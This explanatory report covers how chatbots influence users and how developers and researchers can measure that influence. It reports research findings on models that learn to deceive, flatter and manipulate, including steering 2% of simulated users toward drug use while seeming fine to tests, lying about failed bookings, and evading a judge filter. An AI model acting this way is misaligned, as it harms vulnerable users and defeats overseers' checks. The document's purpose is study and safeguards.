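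Someone has to select the experts and write the briefing materials, so the standard depends on their choices. The standard also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the poll. And it can't be applied to a question that no poll has covered, such as whether the employee should resign.

The six models did not differ significantly overall in their effect on opinion, but user ratings of the conversations varied considerably between models. GPT-5 got lower ratings than the others on most qualities. A developer choosing among these models by user ratings would have learned little about their influence.

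Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the benchmark as a training target. A model trained on it could learn to push opinion in 65 directions, using any tactic that worked.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the model to produce more replies like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones.

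They built four types of conversation. Users asked for help with personal problems, advice on whether to try something harmful, opinions on politics, or help with a booking. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In an example from *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about the experiments, a simulated user with a methamphetamine addiction asks whether to take a small dose to get through the working week, and the trained model tells him that he needs it.

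Few real users would reward such a reply, so the researchers repeated the personal-problems experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information about their character, such as their dependence on the chatbot's advice. The effect remained when the researchers didn't explicitly call these users gullible.

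A little arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the rating by g points among the 2% and lowers it by l points among the other 98%. If the model has to treat everyone the same, encouragement pays only when:

0.02 × g > 0.98 × l

So g has to be more than 49 times as large as l. But if the model can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the 2% and lose nothing with the rest, so any positive g is enough. Information that helps a chatbot personalise its advice, such as a memory of earlier conversations, can also help it find these users.

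Targeted behaviour is hard to detect by sampling. Someone reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2% of users who were targeted. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. The model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

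### Filtering with a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems conversations. The examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in some settings only a little. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking. Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot remarked that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested starting with a shorter film.

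The filter had removed the obvious lies from the training data, but users still disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the model earned reward by avoiding the subject in a way the judge accepted. In one sense, the new behaviour was more influential than the lie, because the remark about subtitles could change whether the user wanted to go at all, while the lie only gave her a false belief about a booking.

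The judge was fairly good at recognising harm in the personal and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour there. The model was trained only on conversations that passed the judge's filter, and these included borderline cases. Selecting replies that users like and the judge accepts also selects for the judge's mistakes. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because each detector removes one form of manipulation while the incentive produces another that may be harder to detect.

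### How much simulated users can show

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided which users would reward harmful replies and wrote the instructions that made them do it. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist and can be identified. They can't show what share of real users would behave like this, or how well a real chatbot could identify them. Williams and colleagues themselves call the setup for advice on harmful actions unrealistic, because the simulated users have a good experience after following bad advice.

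The experiments also provide little evidence about slow influence, because most conversations had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. Better training methods might change that. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't specific to one small model.

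The researchers argue that repeating the experiments on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which ordinary RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. This supports the basic mechanism in a lower-stakes setting. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, however, selecting replies with a standard reward model had little effect on disempowering behaviour. But that test didn't train the model, and the reward didn't come from the user in the conversation, so the model had much less opportunity to exploit individual users.

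Companies have since reported using real users' reactions on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will react to a reply with "Love". Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. But the paper warns that, used alone, this reward would put too much weight on a positive tone. It therefore recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

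*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight new versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Meta trained models to predict five user signals but used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Nie and colleagues found the user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and they regard using them effectively in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem.

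These reports show that companies can use real reactions to improve the measures they care about, and that their researchers are wary of relying on those reactions alone. A week's average engagement can't show whether a chatbot treats 2% of its users differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure with real users was an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

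The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

A small change in weighting can reverse whether training pushes the model towards honesty or flattery. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for an honest reply than for a flattering one, while user ratings are 3 points higher for the flattering reply. With weights of 80% on the primary reward and 20% on user ratings, the honest reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7, also 0.2 points.

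OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users.

The user test was also a weak check on this change, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns to get more thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record an improvement. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

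After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good, and to giving more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to describe known limitations when announcing changes. OpenAI made these commitments a few days after the failure, so they are not evidence of how well the new process worked.

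The episode fits the concern that users' approval can reward harmful behaviour, but it is weak evidence for it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the published account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The behaviour was obvious enough for the company to recognise it within two days of the full release. If the model had flattered only the small minority of users who responded most to flattery, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

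### Keeping the measure out of training

A developer worried about such behaviour might measure how much its chatbot influences people and subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = quality of the reply − λ × predicted influence

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Changing the minus sign to a plus would train a more persuasive chatbot with the same measurements. The AISI team's reward model already used predicted attitude change in this way. A campaigner, an advertiser or the developer's own sales team could therefore use a good measure of influence to increase it.

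In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues reply to a similar worry about their own work. They argue that anyone who wants a particular kind of influence can already reward the result directly, and that avoiding unwanted influence is the harder technical problem. This defence is reasonable for a theoretical framework but less convincing for a large dataset of conversations labelled with their effects, because such data could save a would-be persuader from having to run the trials.

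Even a developer with good intentions has a reason to keep the measure out of training. Suppose the developer penalises predicted influence during training and the score falls by half. The chatbot may be influencing people less, or it may have found ways to influence them that the predictor misses, as the booking model did with its judge. The developer can't tell which from the score it trained on. If the developer uses the measure only to evaluate finished models, a fall in the score is much better evidence that the chatbot is influencing people less.

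Measuring influence in an evaluation doesn't remove the incentive to influence users, because developers already train chatbots on human approval, which can reward influence whether or not anyone measures it. Carroll and colleagues argue that failing to model people's changing preferences does more harm than good. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering reduced some of the harm, so a developer that used no safeguards in training would lose that benefit.

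Evaluation isn't completely separate from training either. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest influence score, it selects partly for errors in the score, as happens when a forecaster picks the best of 12 replies. This pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but it builds up if the developer reuses the same test for every release.

A sensible compromise is to use different measures for training and evaluation. Nie and colleagues did something similar when they trained their chatbot with one kind of preference model and evaluated it with two. But both kinds learned from the same preference data, so they may make the same mistakes. A developer could separate the measures further by using a judge model to remove clear abuses from training, then testing the finished chatbot in a randomised trial with people and questions not used in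 training.

Such a trial would also have to check for effects on small groups of users, which an average can hide. If a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 9 points and has no effect on the rest, the average moves by only 0.18 points. A trial of 10,000 people would include about 200 from that group, or 100 in each condition. By the earlier rule of thumb, with a standard deviation of 22 points, that is barely enough to detect the 9-point effect, even if the researchers already know who those 200 people are.

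## What different developers can observe

A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a trial of 10,000 people without recruiting anyone. It can also see things about them that an outside researcher usually can't, such as how often they come back. How much a company can see depends on how it distributes its models and what other businesses it owns.

The unhappy employee could have almost the same conversation about her job with ChatGPT, a careers website that uses a model through an API, an invented character on a companion app, or a model running on her own laptop. This table shows what the model's developer could technically see in each case. For comparison, the last row shows what an outside researcher could see.

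| Who is looking | Transcripts | Ratings | Return visits | One user over months | Later purchases or posts | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot with accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion | Only if she mentions them or an advertiser reports them | If she answers |
| Model sold through an API | Usually for about 30 days | Only if the customer shares them | The customer's traffic | Rarely | No | No |
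| Business service without retention | Not stored | Only if the customer shares them | The customer's traffic | No | No | No |
| Downloadable model | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Companion app running its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion | Only if she mentions them | If she answers |
| Company with a social network or advertising business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion | Many of them | If she answers |
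| Outside researcher | From participants | From participants | During the study | While she takes part | If she reports them | Yes |

No developer can observe what a user would have done without the chatbot. A company whose users have accounts could estimate the average effect by randomly assigning them to different versions, but it would still have to ask them what they believe.

### How long the companies keep conversations

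The largest consumer services keep conversations long enough for a four-week study. The table lists the main terms from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Service | How long the company keeps chats | Training on chats | Using chats to choose ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Unless the user opts out | On the Free and Go plans |
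| Claude | Up to 5 years in de-identified training data, if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it | No ads |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | While the user's "Keep activity" setting is on | No |

Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* gives a 30-day retention period for users who don't let the company train on their chats. OpenAI and Anthropic remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its software flags it as breaking the rules.

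A company may keep chats for years without being able to follow one person for that long. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, but disconnects them from the user's account. Anthropic also de-identifies the training data it keeps for five years. Such data can show what kinds of conversation people have, but it's hard to link a de-identified chat from March to what the same person did in June. Some simpler records last longer. Google keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their account, so it could know that the employee still visits every evening after it has deleted what she wrote.

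Companies apply separate retention rules to user feedback. Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. When a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity", Google normally stores her chats for only 72 hours, but if she sends feedback, it also collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats and can keep them for three years. A company therefore has more data on people who rate conversations than on people who don't.

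ChatGPT and Gemini can also store details from earlier chats, if the user's settings allow it. This memory might record that in March the employee was thinking of leaving, and that in June they had a new job. But it is designed to personalise replies, and Gemini users can edit or delete its contents. A researcher who used it to measure change would need to save dated copies.

### Models that run inside other products

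If the employee uses the careers website, the website has her account and the developer receives only the requests the website sends. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, and by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. According to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions.

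Thirty days is just long enough for a four-week study, but the developer wouldn't know which requests came from the employee unless the website labelled them. The website could study her much more easily, by randomly assigning each user to one of two models, waiting a month and asking them about their careers.

Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer stores nothing. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, known as Mythos-class, even for these customers. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The same is true of slow influence on a user, but Anthropic set up this system to find misuse. Its staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and the logs contain no later outcomes to compare the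 conversations with.

A developer that releases a downloadable model receives no transcripts when other people run it on their own machines. Meta, for example, cannot see these conversations with its Llama models, but it can see conversations with its own assistant, Meta AI, because it runs that service itself.

### What a company could combine

Meta has unusually varied information about its users. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and ads they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook collects prompts, replies and feedback. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised policy also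 covers measurement and analytics.

Suppose the employee asks Meta AI whether to resign, then announces a new job on Facebook six weeks later. Meta could technically connect the two. But a company's terms may not let it combine the data it has, and the company may not do so even when they allow it.

| Company | What it could technically connect | What its terms allow | What it says it does |
|---|---|---|---|
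| OpenAI | Chats, ad clicks and purchases that advertisers report | Research on chats, and use of advertisers' data to measure and choose ads | Gives advertisers totals and keeps ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers |
| Anthropic | Chats, ratings, return visits and survey answers | Training on chats with permission, and research on de-identified data | Keeps Claude free of ads and doesn't sell user data |
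| Google | Gemini chats, searches, YouTube history and payments | Personalisation from past chats and connected apps, depending on settings | Doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads |
| Meta | AI chats, posts, social contacts and ad clicks | Use of AI chats for personalisation, measurement and analytics | Personalises content and ads from AI chats |

Anthropic has less information from outside the conversation than the other three, but it can ask users directly. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its policy has since July 2026 described the data it collects when people choose to join its studies, surveys or interviews. In a follow-up to its study of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic could invite some users to answer questions a month later and, with their permission, link the answers to their chats.

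Google's position may change. It has started testing ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, for people who connect their other Google apps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google saying that summaries and inferences from those apps may inform the ads. TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* relays a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report that Google is also preparing ads for Gemini itself, with no launch date. The Bureau's report relies partly on a job advertisement for someone to design systems that recognise, over several messages, what a user might want to buy.

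### Purchases after a conversation

Advertisers now send purchase data back to OpenAI, which began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. The ads appear below replies. The current conversation can help determine which ad a user sees, and so can past chats if the user has personalisation turned on.

OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how OpenAI connects an ad to a later purchase. When the employee clicks an ad for a management course, OpenAI adds a code to the address of the page that opens. The seller's website contains a small program from OpenAI, called a pixel, which saves the code in her browser. If she buys the course, the pixel reports the purchase and the code to OpenAI, which uses the code to match the purchase to her click. The seller can also report the purchase from its own servers.

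If the code is missing, OpenAI can try to match her contact details. The pixel converts an email address she types in the seller's form into a scrambled string called a hash. The same address always produces the same hash, so a company that already has her address can recognise her without receiving it again. New pixels do this by default, and OpenAI set 17 August 2026 as the date to extend this to existing ones unless the advertiser opts out. OpenAI may also estimate some links statistically, so its reported totals can include purchases it hasn't matched to a particular click.

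Google can learn about purchases more directly. When someone adds a product to her Google basket from Gemini or pays with Google Pay, Google saves the transaction. It doesn't use her chats to choose ads, but it may use these transactions, depending on her settings.

OpenAI also uses purchases to improve its advertising. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that better measurement helps the company show more relevant ads and build systems that optimise for real outcomes. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads are getting conversion optimization* describes campaigns that aim for purchases or sales enquiries, which work only if advertisers report those results to OpenAI. So OpenAI already has a system that learns which ads to show from what users do after a conversation. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't affect its answers.

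PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* notes that the policy doesn't specify which kinds of purchase data OpenAI receives. This could matter because a record that someone bought "a course" reveals much less than the course's title might.

### Why a purchase doesn't prove influence

Suppose 10,000 people who ask ChatGPT about their careers see the ad for the course, and 200 of them click it and buy. OpenAI could correctly report 200 purchases after a click. Now suppose 10,000 similar people, chosen at random, see no ad, and 150 of them find the course and buy it anyway. Ignoring chance error, the ad caused only 50 of the 200 purchases.

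An ad system that gets better at finding people who are about to buy a course will record more purchases after its ads, even if the ads persuade nobody. Matching each purchase to a click doesn't solve this, because the matched data cover only people who saw the ad.

An advertiser can measure whether its ad caused purchases by having the platform withhold the ad from a random group, but this measures only the ad's effect. If ChatGPT told an employee that she needed a management qualification and showed her an ad for a course, the reply may have influenced her more than the ad did. People in both groups would have received similar replies, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the replies' effect. To measure that, OpenAI would have to vary the replies at random and also count purchases by people who never clicked the ad.

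Purchases are rare, so such a test needs many people. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 2% to 2.2% takes about 80,000 people per group. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a test that large, but almost no university could.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

In 2025, OpenAI and outside researchers at the MIT Media Lab together published two studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, one based on ordinary use and the other on a trial.

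*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs that a user was seeking support or treating ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users and compared their answers with the cues in their conversations. Most conversations contained no emotional cues, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues that were found.

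The survey added people's own descriptions of how they felt about ChatGPT, which the logs lacked. But neither the survey nor the log analysis had a randomised comparison group, so a link between loneliness and emotional conversations doesn't show which came first. The year-long survey of Character.AI users had the same limitation. The people who answered the survey about ChatGPT may also have differed from those who ignored it.

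*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each participant used one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and had one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

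People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with others. Random assignment doesn't explain this result, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. Someone having a lonely month may have talked to it for longer. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. That comparison also depends on how much people chose to use the chatbot.

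The trial also had no group without a chatbot, a limitation Guingrich and Graziano point out in several studies of this kind. The trial could therefore compare ways of using ChatGPT but couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

Outsiders could have run most of the trial themselves by paying participants and building a chatbot on a rented or downloaded model. But only OpenAI had the records needed to search millions of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, pick survey participants by how they used the service, and link their answers to their logs. OpenAI searched the conversations with software so that nobody had to read them. Outsiders can't check the log analysis by repeating it without OpenAI's help, and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

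### Experiments on people who haven't agreed

Companies routinely give random users different versions of a product. OpenAI tells users that it may use their data for research, and most people accept such terms without reading them. Accepting terms this way is much weaker than informed consent, in which people learn what a study involves and can refuse it. Universities normally require informed consent for experiments on people unless an ethics committee waives it. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, obtained approval from Princeton and consent from every participant.

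Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. Over several months ending in early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, and in some comments they claimed to be, for example, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

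The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and a university ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible. The researchers replied that people had to be unaware for the test to be realistic, and that they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. The university issued a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

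The researchers' argument about realism has some merit, because paid persuasion trials are artificial. But the users had come to discuss opinions with other people, and a false story about surviving an assault could affect how someone treats the next real survivor they meet. The researchers also measured persuasion by counting the deltas that users awarded, which has the same weaknesses as any count of announced changes of mind.

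Researchers can often preserve some realism by hiding only part of the experiment, as Lin and colleagues did with their cover story and debriefing. A chatbot developer could ask for volunteers to receive different versions for a few months and explain the details at the end. Volunteers would know that something might vary, but they wouldn't be watching for political arguments in particular.

### Data protection and long studies

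European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent, or another specific legal reason, to use it. Influence also matters most on these subjects. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but a study of how ChatGPT affects people's politics would have to analyse the political ones.

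A company also needs a legal basis for each purpose, so permission for one use doesn't automatically cover another. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI asks users of the Free and Go plans for consent before personalising ads, but relies on its "legitimate interests" to report ad results to advertisers. Following the employee's opinions for six months would be another purpose. The law makes some allowances for scientific research but still requires safeguards.

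A long study needs a way to recognise the same person over time, such as an account number or a code that only the researchers can link to a name. It also has to let people leave. If the employee deletes her chats halfway through, the researchers lose part of her history, and people who delete chats may be the ones who regret what they wrote. One solution is to ask participants at the start whether the researchers may keep their anonymous survey scores if they withdraw. The scores would at least show whether people who left differed from those who stayed.

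### Routes for outside researchers

Recruiting people is still the most dependable method. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 to each participant who completed their Replika trial, about $20,000 in total. They surveyed each participant four times, recorded two interviews, and checked four weeks later whether the participant was still using the chatbot. An outsider can learn more about each participant this way than a company can from its logs, but about far fewer people.

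Outsiders can also ask users to donate their logs. OpenAI lets people export their ChatGPT history, and Europeans have a legal right to transfer their personal data. A donated history can include chats from months before the study began, which participants couldn't reconstruct from memory. But people may delete embarrassing chats before donating, and their chats may describe friends or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

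The two methods work well together. Without OpenAI's cooperation, researchers could recruit 1,000 people who already use ChatGPT, ask a randomly chosen half to stop using it for career advice for a month, then collect surveys and donated logs from everyone. The logs would show who followed the instruction, and the surveys would show whether participants' confidence in making decisions changed.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as harm to mental health or elections. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. The detailed rules for data access took effect in October 2025.

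Whether the law covers a chatbot depends on the product. Facebook and Instagram are designated platforms, so a researcher could argue that the law covers data about Meta AI inside them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. A designation that covered only search might leave out a private conversation about resigning. Researchers have no comparable access under the law to data from a business API or a model running on someone's laptop.

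Even where Article 40 applies, it gives researchers access only to data that a company already has. They could ask for the results of past experiments on users, which would be very useful for studying influence, but they couldn't use the article to make the company run a new trial or survey.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting outside evaluators who would work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about slowing the development of the most powerful AI. The pledges don't by themselves give outsiders access to usage data, because evaluators could examine a model's abilities and the company's safeguards without seeing any user conversations.

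Companies could extend the work of embedded evaluators to cover influence on users. An evaluator might run approved software on the chat logs and take away only totals, much as the OpenAI and MIT researchers did. To measure influence, the company would also need to assign users to different versions of the chatbot at random and invite them to answer questions later. Users would have to agree to that, whoever employed the evaluator.
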